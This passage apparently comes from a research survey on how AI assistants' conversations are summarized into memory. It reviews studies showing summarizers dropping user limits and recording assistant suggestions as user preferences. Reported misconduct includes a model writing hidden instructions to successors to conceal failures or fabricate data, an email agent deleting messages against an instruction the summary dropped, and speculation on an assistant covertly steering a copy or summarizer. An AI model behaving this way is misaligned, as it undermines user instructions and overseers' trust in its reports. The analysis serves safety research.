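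Oesterheld, Cooper and colleagues (2024) tested models from several companies on Newcomb-like problems, including some with an agreed answer and some on which decision theorists disagree. The models' views differed considerably. Those that did better on the questions with agreed answers tended to be more favourable to evidential decision theory, and models were fairly consistent across different types of question. More capable models might therefore be more open to the third premise. But the researchers measured models' answers to stated problems. An assistant planning a holiday would have to notice that it was in such a situation, and then act on its view.

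#### Prediction without a tie

An assistant doesn't need the third premise if it can predict its copy well enough. Suppose it knows that, given a firm recommendation and a polite reply, it would write "leaning towards Porto" about 80% of the time. Slanting the answer then works through ordinary cause and effect, so causal decision theory recommends it too. Shared weights would help the assistant predict the summary because it could consider what it would write itself.

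This version seems more plausible than the one with a tie because it assumes less. The first premise still has to hold, and the assistant has to guess the summarizer's instructions, which it usually can't see. But the summarizer only needs predictable habits; it no longer has to care about later sessions or want to help. A different model's habits can also be predictable, especially if its developer publishes the prompt, so changing the weights would make this harder but wouldn't rule it out.

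#### LCDT

*LCDT, A Myopic Decision Theory* (Shimi and Hubinger, 2021) proposes "lonely causal decision theory", which would block both versions. An LCDT agent works out the consequences of its actions as causal decision theory does, but assumes its decision has no effect on the decisions of any other agent, including its future selves and copies. In the causal diagrams of Everitt and colleagues, this amounts to deleting every arrow from the agent's decision to another agent's decision before working out what to do.

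An assistant that used LCDT and counted the summarizer as an agent would choose its answer as if the answer could not affect the summary. Slanting the answer would lose 0.1 now and appear to gain nothing, so the assistant would have no reason to exploit a tie or a prediction, even if it cared about later sessions. The path-specific objectives of Farquhar and colleagues have a similar aim but change the reward in training, whereas LCDT would change how the trained model reasons.

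One difficulty is deciding what counts as an agent. A summarizer that the assistant regards as software, like a spell-checker, would keep its arrow, and the assistant could go on using it. The user is certainly an agent, so an LCDT assistant would also assume that its advice can't change what the traveller does, and it couldn't justify giving good advice by its effects on her. Shimi and Hubinger suggest giving such an agent a different kind of goal, such as imitating some process as accurately as possible. That would avoid the problem, but it would be a different way to build an assistant.

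Nobody knows how to train a model to follow a particular decision theory reliably, or how to check that it does. LCDT would also require the assistant to act on an assumption it could see was false, since it can read in its memory how earlier answers shaped the notes. Training might well remove this assumption if dropping it improved the score.

#### What models have been seen to do

No study appears to show a model silently cooperating with a copy in this way. The closest reports involve explicit messages. According to Chu, OpenAI has reported that a model wrote instructions to itself in compaction summaries during reinforcement learning. In one case, the successor obeyed restrictions its predecessor had invented. OpenAI also flagged instructions to hide failures or make up missing data without saying so in 2.15% of one model's summaries and 0.27% of another's. It says better grading lowered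 the rate in later runs.

A model in that position writes the summary itself, in the middle of a task, for a successor working on the same task. It can state what it wants, and it has a reason to if training scores the finished task. Neither would be true with a separate summarizer that runs after the session. The reports show that training can produce models that give their successors bad instructions, which makes it more important to prevent the assistant from writing the summary. But they are little evidence that a copy of the assistant, working as the summarizer, would help it pass on such instructions.

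### The missing experiment

The most direct way to settle these arguments would be to compare summaries from summarizers that differ only in whether they share the assistant's weights. No published experiment appears to do this, though several come close.

*Beyond Token Savings* (2026) kept one Qwen agent fixed on 25 software tasks and changed the model that summarized its work. The agent solved 53.3% of the tasks with its own summaries, 37.3% with summaries by Qwen3.5-9B, and 28.0% with summaries by Google's Gemma-4-12B. When the system combined summaries with another way of compressing the context, the scores were 68.0%, 62.7% and 66.7%. The agent did best with its own summaries both times, but the order of the two outside models reversed, so the evidence for an advantage from a shared developer is inconsistent. Shared weights may not explain the agent's lead either, because the outside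 summarizers were also smaller models, and 25 tasks are too few to measure such differences precisely. In a check on 20 samples from a research task, *Recursive Language Models* (2025) found comparable performance with GPT-5 and the much smaller GPT-5-nano as summarizers. *SUMONE* (2026) compares agents that summarize their own work with summarizers trained for the job, so its results don't separate the effect of shared weights from that of training.

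*Can LLM Agents Organize Their Own Memory?* (Fu, Qi et al., 2026) has the best design, although it addresses a different question. Three models each built a memory from the same long conversations, and every model then answered 1,540 questions using every memory. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| Model that wrote the memory | Read by GPT-5.6 Luna | Read by Gemini 3 Flash | Read by DeepSeek V4 Flash |
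|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | **92.34** | 92.79 | 93.18 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 91.95 | **91.17** | 93.12 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 92.01 | 92.86 | **92.73** |

The bold figures, for models reading their own memories, average 92.1%, and the other six average 92.7%. Each model counts equally often as writer and as reader in both averages, so differences in ability cancel out. The gap is about nine questions out of 1,540, which could easily be chance. Models therefore showed no sign of understanding their own copies' notes better than other models' notes, at least in a system where the reader can go back to the original conversation.

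This was not certain in advance, because wording does affect how models use a memory. In *Rosetta Memory* (2026), a model rewrote memories while keeping the same names, numbers and dates, but the answers of the models that read them still varied substantially.

The experiment by Fu and colleagues tests whether a model reads its copy's notes better, while the arguments in this section concern whether a model summarizes its copy's words differently. The same design would work with assistants as rows and summarizers as columns. Researchers would have two or more models of similar ability hold the same conversations with simulated users, then have each model summarize all the transcripts. They would count how many of the assistant's claims and mistakes reached the summary, and whether the summary presented them as the user's views. If sharing weights matters, the counts would be higher where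 the assistant and summarizer are the same model than the averages for that assistant and that summarizer would predict.

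## How much of a conversation survives summarization

Any summarizer has to leave things out, whether or not it shares the assistant's weights. These omissions can change later sessions as much as the summary itself, and several studies from 2026 measured how much goes missing.

### Grounding, coverage and attribution

Faithfulness has three parts. A summary is grounded if everything in it has a basis in the transcript. It has coverage if it includes everything that later sessions need. Its attribution is correct if it credits each statement to whoever made it.

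Suppose the traveller has settled on Porto and asks the assistant to find a guesthouse for her and her sister. She tells it not to book anything until her sister confirms the dates. The assistant replies that Ribeira, the old quarter by the river, is the best area to stay in. She has to leave and says she'll be back on Friday. A summarizer writes: "Looking for a guesthouse in Porto with her sister. She says Ribeira is the best area. Don't book until the sister confirms the dates. Back on Friday."

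This summary is grounded, because every statement in it appears in the transcript, and it covers everything the next session needs. But it fails on attribution, because the remark about Ribeira came from the assistant, not the user. On Friday the assistant will probably look only in Ribeira, as if the user had asked for that.

Another summarizer writes: "Looking for a guesthouse in Porto with her sister. The assistant recommended Ribeira. Back on Friday." This summary is accurate and credits each statement to the right speaker, but it omits the instruction about booking. If the assistant can make bookings, it may find a good room on Friday and book it.

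Failures of coverage are harder to spot than failures of grounding or attribution, which leave a sentence that someone can compare with the transcript. A user reading through her stored memories would have to notice that something is missing. Coverage is also harder to judge when the memory is written, because what later sessions need depends on what the user asks for next.

### Limits that stop applying

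Most measurements of coverage come from compaction, in which software replaces the earlier part of a running session with a summary so that the session can continue. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied what compaction does to side constraints in *Lost in Context Compaction*. Side constraints are instructions about how to carry out a task, and they apply until they expire or the user withdraws them. In "email Sarah, but show me the draft before sending anything from now on", the email is the task and showing drafts is the side constraint.

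Their first experiment imitated a reported incident in which an agent deleted someone's emails. They gave an inbox of 460 emails to an agent running on gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model, and asked it to suggest which emails to delete, adding "don't act until I tell you to". The inbox exceeded the agent's context limit, so the software compacted the session when it passed 100,000 tokens. A scripted user then told the agent to continue, without approving any deletion. Before compaction, the agent deleted nothing in any of 100 sessions. Afterwards it deleted emails in 30 of them, and in 28 of those 30 the summary had left out the instruction.

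The 100 sessions came from only 20 summaries, each continued with five different phrases such as "Go on", so they are weaker evidence than 100 independent runs. Even so, the agent deleted emails much more often when the summary lacked the instruction (28 of 75 sessions) than when the summary kept it (2 of 25).

Repeating the instruction in the first message after compaction reduced the number of sessions with deletions from 30 to 13. In one of the 13, the agent itself wrote something resembling an approval and then deleted an email. In another, it asked for confirmation and called the deletion tool at the same time. The tool did not require approval, so the instruction was the only safeguard.

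Wang and colleagues then ran a larger test with 15 side constraints, such as using metric units or never opening files in a confidential folder. They put each constraint into the first user message of long transcripts of ordinary chat, agents using tools, and online research. On average, the compactors kept 17% of the constraints. The results varied widely, even for one model. With the same prompt, GPT-5.4-mini kept 98% of the constraints in research transcripts and 6.7% in chat.

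### Effective retention

A constraint can be present in a summary without affecting what the next model does, so Wang and colleagues also tested behaviour. A probing model read the summary and chose between two responses to a new request, one that obeyed the constraint and one that broke it. A model that has never seen the constraint will still pick the obedient response about half the time. Effective retention corrects for this:

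ER = (c_summary − c_none) / (c_restated − c_none)

Here c_summary is how often the model obeys the constraint after reading the summary, c_none is how often it obeys when the transcript never contained the constraint, and c_restated is how often it obeys when the constraint is repeated directly after the summary. A value of 1 means the summary works as well as restating the constraint, and 0 means the model obeys no more often than if the user had never mentioned it.

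Wang and colleagues gave three probing models the same summaries of tool-use transcripts. The first four rows show how often each model obeyed.

| What the model read | gpt-oss-120b | Qwen3-30B-A3B | Gemma-4-E4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full transcript without the constraint | 46.1% | 44.5% | 37.9% |
| Full transcript with the constraint | 65.1% | 45.7% | 39.3% |
| Summary | 58.5% | 59.8% | 45.8% |
| Summary with the constraint restated | 98.3% | 99.9% | 99.4% |
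| Effective retention | 23.8% | 27.6% | 12.8% |

For gpt-oss-120b, the summary raised compliance by 12.4 points, which is 23.8% of the 52.2-point gain from restating the constraint. All three models complied more than 98% of the time when the constraint was in their context, so they were able to follow it.

However, in the row for the full transcript with the constraint, Qwen3 and Gemma-4 obeyed hardly more often than if the user had never stated it, even though they had her exact words about 100,000 tokens back. Both did better with the summary. Only gpt-oss-120b obeyed less often after summarization than with the full transcript. Effective retention therefore measures how far a summary falls short of restating the constraint, not how much damage summarization did. It also stays slightly above zero when almost no constraints survive. On the same transcripts, a crude method that kept only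 the last five turns retained 0.4% of the constraints but had an effective retention of 4.6%, perhaps because models choose differently when they have less to read.

Retention was much higher for short transcripts, reaching about 90% on tool-use transcripts of 10,000 tokens. Summaries were usually a few hundred tokens long regardless of what they summarized, so longer transcripts left less room for each instruction. One compactor also kept more of the constraints that came later, retaining 36% from the first user message, 57% from the middle of the transcript and 80% from the last user message.

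Adding an explicit instruction to preserve every constraint raised retention on chat transcripts from 1.3% to 24.8% for one model and from 3.3% to 37.6% for another. A separate small model did much better by reading each user message as it arrived and keeping a running list of constraints, which the software attached to the summary. This method retained 90% to 95% of constraints, and compliance rose above 93%. The test favored this method because most of its constraints began with "For the rest of this session", while real users often don't say that an instruction is meant to last.

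### Goals outlast limits

Real conversations seem to lose less. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* examined 44 real sessions between programmers and Claude Code, each with at least one compaction. Claude Sonnet 5 extracted 269 constraints that users had stated before a compaction and judged that the summaries that followed lost 19% of them. GPT-5.6 Sol, judging the same constraints, put the loss at 24.5%. The judge's instructions describe the constraints as human-validated, but the account of the method doesn't explain that check.

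Part of the gap between this result and the 17% retention in the larger test exists because the two tests counted different things. More than a third of the 269 constraints specify what to build, such as a required feature, and summaries dropped only 6.2% of those. They dropped 35.9% of instructions about how to work, such as pausing for review between phases, and 36.8% of those about what to leave alone. These last two categories are closer to what Wang and colleagues call side constraints.

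The remaining gap probably has several causes. Wang and colleagues inserted constraints into unrelated transcripts, so a summarizer had some reason to treat the constraints as incidental. But when they tested 126 constraints that were already part of programming tasks, no compactor kept more than 28.6% of them. Most of their compactors were open-weight models, while the real sessions ran on Claude Code, so summarizer quality may explain much of the difference.

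The Claude Code study suggests that a summarizer keeps the information needed to continue the task, and that the limits are needed only to continue it correctly. An agent can also recover its goal by rereading the files it has produced, but it can't recover an instruction that existed only in the conversation if the summary omits it.

The same pattern appeared when agents had to rebuild a program from scratch under three rules against cheating: no copying, no internet access, and original work only. On average, the first summary of a run dropped about one of the three rules and the tenth lacked about two, even though the prompt explicitly asked for constraints that should persist. Claude Opus 4.6 dropped an average of 0.5 rules per summary, and GPT-5.3-Codex dropped 2.7.

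Task scores barely reflected any of this. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 each did about as well when the software compacted at 160,000 tokens as at 380,000, although the lower threshold produced several times as many summaries. A developer who looked only at task scores would therefore conclude that the summaries were fine.

Agents don't always break a rule that the summary has dropped. In the rebuilding task, they broke dropped rules in 0.6% of cases and preserved rules in 0.3%. In the real sessions, among rules that came up again, they broke 7 of 24 dropped rules and 26 of 137 preserved ones. Chance could explain either difference. Half of the dropped rules in the real sessions never came up again. Of the 12 Claude Opus 4.6 runs that broke a rule, 10 did so before the first summary, so compaction can't have caused those violations.

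The inbox experiment gives stronger evidence of harm because the task repeatedly gave the agent reasons to take the forbidden action. Omitting a limit from a summary does the most damage when the limit conflicts with the user's goal, and that conflict is often why the user set the limit.

### Questions that nobody has asked yet

Developers can test a summary by checking whether a model that reads it can still do what the user currently wants. *Evaluating Context Compaction on the Questions That Come Later* (Yao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) shows how misleading this test can be. The study used 300 short passages with several questions each. For most questions, annotators had marked the sentences needed for the answer. One question was known when the passage was shortened, and the others stayed hidden until afterwards. The main comparison was with random deletion, which keeps the same amount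 of text regardless of its importance.

One method used a model, gpt-6-luna, to judge which sentences were needed to answer a question known in advance, and kept the top quarter. The same model then answered the question from those sentences.

| Text the model read | Known question | Hidden questions |
|---|---|---|
| Full passage | 89% | 89% |
| Quarter selected for the known question | 77% | 67% |
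| Random quarter | 67% | 68% |

Selecting text for the known question improved results on that question by about ten points but didn't help on the others. For example, one passage is about the Russian poet Pushkin, and the known question asks whether he was a published author with a literary reputation. The method kept the two sentences that answer it but deleted the one about his transfer from the capital in 1820, which a hidden question asked about. Random deletion happened to keep that sentence.

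Hidden questions that relied on some of the same sentences as the known question scored 4.3 points higher than under random deletion. The other hidden questions scored 2.9 points lower, because selecting sentences for the known question kept only 18% of their evidence, while random deletion would keep 25%. A good score on the current question therefore carries over to later questions only to the extent that they need the same information.

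Summaries written by language models behaved similarly. When Yao and colleagues told two models the known question, the models' summaries supported correct answers to it 88.5% and 89.2% of the time, about as often as the full passage. On hidden questions, one model's summaries did 2.9 points worse than random deletion, and the other's did not beat it by more than chance could explain. Summaries written for unknown later questions beat random deletion on the hidden questions by 7.6 and 10.9 points, but still did worse than a method that deleted the least informative words.

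The advantage of selecting for the current question carried over to later questions in one setting, recorded customer service sessions. Each tool call needed an identifier such as an order number, and later calls often needed identifiers from the same parts of the record. Selecting for the next call beat random deletion by 22.3 points on later calls. A coding agent's work in the middle of a task may be more like these sessions than like the passages about Pushkin.

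A summarizer that runs after a chat session has a harder task, because the next conversation may be about something else. If the traveller mentions while looking for a guesthouse that her sister can't manage stairs, a summary could omit this and still let a model carry on a discussion of prices without trouble. The reward in COMEM compares the agent's very next action with and without the summary, so it tests the summary on the current conversation. Training on that reward doesn't particularly favor keeping a remark about stairs.

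### Heavier compression and repeated rewriting

Shorter summaries also lose more. In *Facts as First-Class Objects*, Zahn and Chana (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4.5 compress 2,000 made-up facts about drugs from 111,000 characters to about 3,000. They then asked it questions about 20 of the facts. The model answered 40% correctly and said it didn't have the information for the other 60%.

The 40% is a rough estimate because the test had only 20 questions. It is also hard to reconcile with the length of the summary, because 40% of 2,000 facts is 800, and 3,000 characters leave fewer than four for each. The facts in the test were probably easier to keep than most, so the real loss may have been greater. Zahn and Chana also propose replacing summaries with a database of separate facts, and heavily compressing a list of numbers is a test that favours the database. The absence of wrong answers is more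 encouraging, but it depended on somebody asking, and users don't usually ask an assistant whether it has forgotten a rule.

Their second test was closer to a working conversation. Its 88 turns included 20 project decisions, each mentioned once, such as avoiding a particular database because the client had vetoed it. The researchers summarized the conversation, added more work, summarized again, and repeated the process.

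| Rounds of summarization | Total compression | Decisions preserved |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 to 1 | 91% |
| 2 | 17 to 1 | 62% |
| 3 | 31 to 1 | 46% |

Compression and the number of rounds increased together here, so their effects can't be separated. Zahn and Chana report that the model kept working with full confidence and produced output that violated the decisions it had lost.

Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs*, isolated the effect of repeatedly revising memories. They took 19 visual puzzles that GPT-5.4 could solve every time without any memory, had it write general lessons from the correct solutions, and then had it retry the puzzles with those lessons. When it wrote the lessons from all the solutions at once, it still solved every puzzle. When it revised them after each puzzle, its accuracy fell to about 53% by the tenth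 round. The solutions were the same in both cases, so the damage came from repeated revision. In ten further runs on a larger set of puzzles, average accuracy fell from 58.5% with no memory to 38.5% after ten rounds.

A summary that drops a limit loses coverage. Zhang and colleagues found that revised lessons also became too general or merged things that didn't belong together, which adds claims the evidence doesn't support. In a memory about a person, "prefers quiet hotels for work trips" might turn into "prefers quiet hotels" and then into "dislikes noise".

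### From one session to the next

These experiments mostly concern summaries within a session. The inbox experiment, the inserted constraints, the Claude Code sessions and the project decisions all involve a model continuing the same work from a summary. The passages in Yao and colleagues' main experiment aren't conversations. The puzzles do involve a memory that lasts from one task to another, but it holds problem-solving advice, none of which came from a user.

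For a single ordinary chat, the compaction figures probably overstate the loss. Few chats reach 100,000 tokens, and Wang and colleagues found much higher retention in short transcripts. Some omissions would also be correct. "Don't act until I tell you to" applies to one inbox on one afternoon, and carrying it into every later session would be a nuisance. A summarizer that writes long-term memory has to separate temporary instructions like this from lasting ones, such as asking before spending money. None of these studies tested how well models do that.

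These figures may understate the loss over many sessions. Each session adds to a store of limited size, so compression increases even if every chat is short. Consolidation also rewrites the store repeatedly. If each rewrite has a 95% chance of keeping a given line, and nothing restores a lost line, the line has about a one in five chance of surviving 30 rewrites. Real stores won't behave this regularly, because users repeat themselves and some lines are easier to keep than others.

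How the rewriting works should matter a great deal. The consolidation agent in Codex works only from the extracts, so it can't restore a line they left out. A dream in Claude Managed Agents can recover what an earlier dream missed if the developer includes old transcripts. Rereading transcripts this way is closer to the single pass that left GPT-5.4's accuracy intact.

The closest test of long conversations is a small part of Yao and colleagues' study. They compacted each of ten long conversations four times as it grew, so anything dropped was permanently lost. At the end, memories that contained the evidence for a question scored 13.3 points higher than equally long memories without it, in all ten conversations. But the test couldn't show whether careful selection was better than random deletion. A model with an empty memory already picked the right answer from four choices 81.4% of the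 time, which left little room for any method to improve the score.

Users also have a harder time making up for instructions lost between sessions. Someone watching an agent work can repeat an instruction when the agent goes wrong, but a traveller who told the assistant in March to check with her sister may assume in May that it still has that instruction, and so not repeat it.

### Changes that nobody intends

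If only the summarizer can write to memory, the assistant can't delete a user's instruction not to book anything. But the summarizer can leave the instruction out, which has the same effect, and the assistant will then treat booking as permitted in the next session. This can happen without bad intent from either model. The user may have given the instruction clearly and the assistant may have obeyed it at the time, but the summarizer kept only what looked useful.

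The loss also tends to give the assistant more freedom. In the Claude Code sessions, limits went missing about six times as often as descriptions of what to build, so a later session tends to start with the same goal and fewer restrictions on how to reach it. Users would soon complain if goals were lost as often, but they may not find out that a limit is missing until the assistant has broken it.

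Training could make this worse. A limit usually slows a task down, since an assistant that has to wait for the sister's answer can't finish the booking on Friday. A summarizer rewarded for the next session's score would therefore get a higher reward by leaving out the instruction to wait. A grader who checked only that every line of the summary was true wouldn't catch the omission. Rewarding accuracy protects against this only if the grader also looks for what is missing. Links from each note back to the transcript have the same weakness, because an omitted line has no link.

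The assistant can affect these omissions without mentioning the limit. Long replies after the user's instruction lengthen the transcript and push the instruction further from its end, and in the tests by Wang and colleagues both changes made a summary less likely to keep it. No study shows a model doing this deliberately. But summarizers so often lose limits by accident that an auditor who finds the booking instruction missing can't tell from that one case whether the assistant contributed.

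## What happens to the assistant's own words in the summary

Summarizers drop a lot of what users say and usually even more of what the assistant says. When a summary keeps some of the assistant's advice, its effect on later sessions depends largely on whose view it appears to be.

### One suggestion, four outcomes

Suppose the traveller asks which part of Porto to stay in, and the assistant recommends Ribeira. She replies, "Thanks, I'll have a look," and ends the conversation. A summarizer can treat the recommendation in four ways.

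| What the summarizer does | What it writes | What the assistant probably does next time |
|---|---|---|
| Drops the suggestion | "Looking for a guesthouse in Porto." | Asks which area she wants, or recommends Ribeira again |
| Keeps it as the assistant's suggestion | "The assistant suggested Ribeira. She said she'd have a look." | Asks what she thought of Ribeira |
| Keeps it as a bare fact | "Ribeira is the best area to stay in Porto." | Starts with Ribeira, and may mention other areas |
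| Keeps it as the user's preference | "Prefers to stay in Ribeira." | Lists guesthouses in Ribeira only |

When the summary records a claim only as a bare fact, the assistant will read that Ribeira is the best area without knowing that this came from one of its own earlier answers, which may have been a guess. *MEMGUARD* (Ha, Kim and colleagues, 2026) gives a more serious example. A memory store holds a warning that ibuprofen can trigger symptoms in people with asthma, a note that the user's friend took it for a headache and felt better, and a general recommendation of common painkillers for headaches. When the user asks whether to take ibuprofen for a headache, the search may rank the friend's story and the recommendation above the warning because they match the question more closely. The assistant can still look up a claim about painkillers or Porto and find out if it's wrong.

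The assistant can check "Prefers to stay in Ribeira" only by asking the traveller, and developers often discourage that because users don't like repeating themselves. OpenAI's *Context Engineering for Personalization*, a guide with sample code for a travel assistant, gives typical instructions. The assistant should apply relevant memories automatically, avoid repeating them to the user unless it has to confirm a critical constraint, and ask a question only when a memory affects the booking and the user's intent is unclear. A false preference makes the traveller's intent look clear, so the assistant has no reason to ask.

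Preferences also apply more widely than facts. The line about the best area matters only for trips to Porto, but consolidation could turn "prefers to stay in Ribeira" into "prefers old riverside districts", which would affect a trip to Seville too.

A stored preference can also change what the assistant leaves out. *Remembered as Brief* (2026) compares answers to the same question, with the same saved facts, after changing one line of memory about the user. Either the user states the line, the model writes it down after a remark in an earlier chat, or a web page plants it. Some questions concern decisions, such as whether to buy term or whole life insurance. The study reports that stored preferences can lead an assistant to omit information that the decision depends on, without telling the user. The traveller would have the same problem if she never saw the guesthouses outside Ribeira.

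A false preference can also produce real evidence for itself. If the assistant lists only guesthouses in Ribeira, the traveller will probably book one of them. The next summarizer will then read that she chose Ribeira and have good reason to keep the line. This outcome gives the assistant's original suggestion the most influence, because none of the other three narrows her choices as much.

### What ChatGPT has stored about its users

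*The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Wu and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence from a real product. It uses ChatGPT data that 80 people requested under the European Union's data protection law and donated to research, including 2,050 stored memories.

To find out who had initiated these memories, the researchers searched the users' messages for words such as "remember", "store" and "add to memory". They found an explicit request behind only 84 entries, or 4%, so ChatGPT apparently saved the other 96% unprompted. The actual figure may be somewhat lower than 96%, because the search would have missed requests worded differently.

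Dash and colleagues then checked how much of each entry came from the user. On average, 47% of an entry's tokens appeared in the message that triggered it, and 63% appeared in the user's messages from that conversation. Adding the memories ChatGPT had already written raised the figure to 84%, which they take as a sign that the memories are faithful. But with those earlier memories included, a false entry could count as support for a later one.

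The researchers also had GPT-4o rate how well each entry followed from the user's side of the history. It rated 77% as directly stated or paraphrased, 14% as logical inferences, 5% as weakly supported, and 4% as unsupported or contradicted. Two of the researchers rated a sample of 50 entries and agreed with GPT-4o about 94% of the time. Some of the low ratings were unfair because GPT-4o couldn't see files that users had uploaded. Others were deserved, such as the "weakly supported" rating for "User likes Nirvana", which ChatGPT stored after a user asked for bands like Nirvana.

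These figures are hard to apply to a separate summarizer because the acting assistant wrote the entries itself during the conversation, using ChatGPT's older memory tool. A summarizer that reads the transcript afterwards might do better or worse.

The other limit is that Dash and colleagues never compared the entries with the assistant's replies, so their results don't show how many of the roughly 470 entries that weren't stated or paraphrased began as something ChatGPT had said. In one probable case, a user asked ChatGPT to change somebody's occupation to something more interesting, but not travel writer or photographer. ChatGPT then stored the person's occupation as "creative director for a sustainable fashion brand", which the user's message doesn't mention. The person may have been fictional, in which case the invention did no harm. The 77% could also include entries that began with the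 assistant, since it would count any opinion that a user repeated after the assistant had suggested it.

Preferences also make up a large part of what ChatGPT stores. About 52% of the entries contained psychological information, and 73% of those, or about 38% of all entries, recorded a desire, a category that includes preferences, wishes and goals. An assistant's suggestion recorded as the user's preference would therefore not stand out.

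### When a suggestion changes owner

A direct test of misattribution has to keep the claim the same and change only who made it. Zhan, Guo and colleagues (2026) did this in *When Memory Becomes Authority*, using 50 records of customer service conversations. They wrote seven pairs of histories for each record. In one history of each pair, the user stated a claim directly. In the other, the claim came from a source that couldn't speak for the user, such as a web document or a tool, and the user never adopted it. One of the seven types of pair tested whether an assistant's suggestion would become a user's decision.

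Zhan and colleagues then had seven models summarize all 700 histories under seven sets of instructions, most of them adapted from widely used memory systems. They count an "authority upgrade" when a stored memory implies a use that its source doesn't permit. For example, a record that the assistant suggested Ribeira permits a later session to mention the suggestion. Changing it to a record that the traveller prefers Ribeira is an upgrade, because the new record implies that a later session may book there.

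When a claim didn't come from the user, the summarizers dropped it in 74.0% of cases, kept it with its source in 8.2%, and upgraded it to a bare fact or a claim credited to the user in 17.8%. More than two-thirds of the surviving claims had therefore lost the source that limited their use. Upgrades occurred in 48 of the 49 combinations of model and instructions. In the other, the summarizer dropped all 350 claims that hadn't come from the user.

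The upgrade rate varied widely between models, averaging 5.2% for GPT-5.5 and 30.4% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, but a low rate can simply mean that a model stores little. To control for this, Zhan and colleagues marked the claim and required the summarizer to keep it. The upgrade rate rose to 55.8%. When the instructions also required the summarizer to preserve the speaker, the degree of certainty and any endorsement by the user, the rate fell to 9.9%, and the summarizers kept almost as many claims as before. Most upgrades therefore seem to happen because the instructions don't ask the summarizer to preserve the source.

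These errors affected what agents did later. The researchers gave seven models a memory that had lost its source and a task that called for the stored value. On average, the models took the forbidden action 50.3% of the time. In a test where the system had to write, find and use its own memories, it took the forbidden action in 16.9% of cases.

The results pool all seven types of claim, most of which come from tools and outside documents, so they don't show how often a summarizer turned an assistant's suggestion into a user's decision. The instructions were also adapted to a common format, so the rates for instructions based on a product such as Mem0 or Letta don't measure the product itself.

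Other tests of memory errors are relevant to this question but don't answer it. *HaluMem* (Chen, Niu and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which an assistant tells a user that she once mentioned the support of her friends Linda and Mark. She thanks it and refers to "my friends Linda and Joseph", but the memory system stores Mark, the assistant's mistake, instead of Joseph, the name the user gave. *Stale, Misattributed, or Late* (2026) measures misattribution between people. In a store built from ten conversations, 54% of the prompts for questions about speakers who shared a name with somebody else contained a fact from another speaker's conversation. Filtering by conversation partner reduced this to 30%. A system that confuses two people with the same name may still be good at telling a user from an assistant.

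No published study appears to measure how often, in ordinary chat, a summarizer records an assistant's suggestion as the user's own view. The cases Zhan and colleagues built are clearer than most conversations, because the user either states the whole claim or never adopts it. The traveller's "Thanks, I'll have a look" falls between the two, as would "sounds good" or "I suppose so".

### Rules for using the assistant's turns

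Developers can reduce misattribution by restricting which parts of the transcript the summarizer may use. The strictest rule gives it only the user's messages. *JustMem* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) does this in a system that stores short "memory cards", each linked to its source conversation. The model that writes the cards never sees the assistant's replies, so it can't copy them, but it also can't interpret user messages that depend on them. If the assistant lists three guesthouses and the traveller replies, "Let's go with the second one," a summarizer that reads only her messages can't tell which one she chose. The assistant can also still influence the memory through what it leads the user to say.

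In OpenAI's guide, notes also come "only from explicit user messages", but the system relies on the assistant to follow this rule. The assistant sees the whole conversation and writes the notes itself, and a second model then merges them into long-term memory. The assistant's instructions allow only what the user has stated or clearly confirmed, and forbid guesses and assumptions. They also tell it to avoid phrases such as "User said...". A note would therefore read "Prefers to stay in Ribeira" whether the traveller raised the idea or only agreed to it. The second model doesn't receive the transcript, so it can't distinguish the two cases.

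*Jarvis* (2026), a design for a voice assistant, saves a personal fact to the user's profile only if a separate decision step concludes that the fact is lasting and that the user either stated it outright or asked for it to be saved. A limit such as "only sixty dollars tonight" stays with that evening's task. Only an explicit correction can replace a saved record. This check would probably keep Ribeira out of the profile, since the traveller has stated nothing.

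Some systems store the assistant's words if the user has reacted to them. *MemReader* (Kang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes two models trained to write memories. The prompt for the 0.6-billion-parameter model accepts factual statements from the assistant only if the user "acknowledged or responded to" them. This test is loose, because even a reply like "I'll have a look" would pass. The 4-billion-parameter model learned from examples generated under the opposite rule, which was to store anything of long-term value, whether it came from the user or the assistant.

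In one example, the larger model made the opposite mistake. One person had recommended a hiking trail, and the other replied that she was "gonna give it a try". Because the recommendation was already in memory, the model discarded the exchange as pleasantries, and the store lost the fact that she had accepted the suggestion.

Another approach is to keep everybody's statements and label them. The prompts in *ETAMem* (2026) process one message at a time and credit opinions to the speaker, with verbs such as "thinks" or "believes". For one set of conversations, the prompt reduces any message that is mainly a task or its solution to one line recording that the speaker discussed the topic. This keeps long answers from filling the store but discards their content.

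*DyadMem* (Tao, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) sorts memories into six types. Two describe the user, and a "fact" must be something the user provided. Three describe the assistant in relation to that user: its role, its ways of working with her, and the rules it has learned from her feedback. The sixth records events in their shared history. A suggestion the user hasn't accepted fits best there.

The table applies these rules to the recommendation of Ribeira, assuming that the summarizer follows them.

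| Rule | Where it appears | What becomes of "Ribeira is the best area" |
|---|---|---|
| Read only the user's messages | JustMem | Stays in the transcript unless she repeats it |
| Store only what the user states or confirms | OpenAI's guide | Stays out until she agrees, then becomes her preference |
| Store the assistant's statements if the user responded | MemReader, smaller model | Probably enters memory, since she replied |
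| Treat both speakers alike | MemReader, larger model | Enters memory if it seems useful later |
| Credit every opinion to its speaker | ETAMem | Becomes something the assistant thinks, or one line about the topic |
| Use separate types of memory | DyadMem | Becomes an event in their shared history |

### What it costs to leave the assistant out

Users sometimes want to know what the assistant told them, such as which guesthouse it recommended in March. LongMemEval, a benchmark of 500 questions about long chat histories, includes 56 about something the assistant said.

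JustMem got 18 of the 56 questions about the assistant's words right (32.1%) when it answered from its memory cards alone. When it could also reopen the original conversation, it got 53 right (94.6%). In the other three cases, it failed to find the right conversation. Reopening conversations added 45 correct answers across all 500 questions, and 35 of these were on the questions about the assistant's words.

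Other systems have the same weakness to different degrees. The table gives some of Kang and colleagues' LongMemEval results, in percent.

| System | Questions about what the user said | Questions about what the assistant said | All questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memobase | 92.9 | 23.2 | 72.4 |
| Mem0 | 82.9 | 26.8 | 66.4 |
| Zep | 92.9 | 75.0 | 63.8 |
| MemReader, larger model | 94.3 | 73.2 | 83.0 |
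| MemReader, smaller model | 95.7 | 75.0 | 80.2 |
| EverMemOS | 97.1 | 85.7 | 83.0 |

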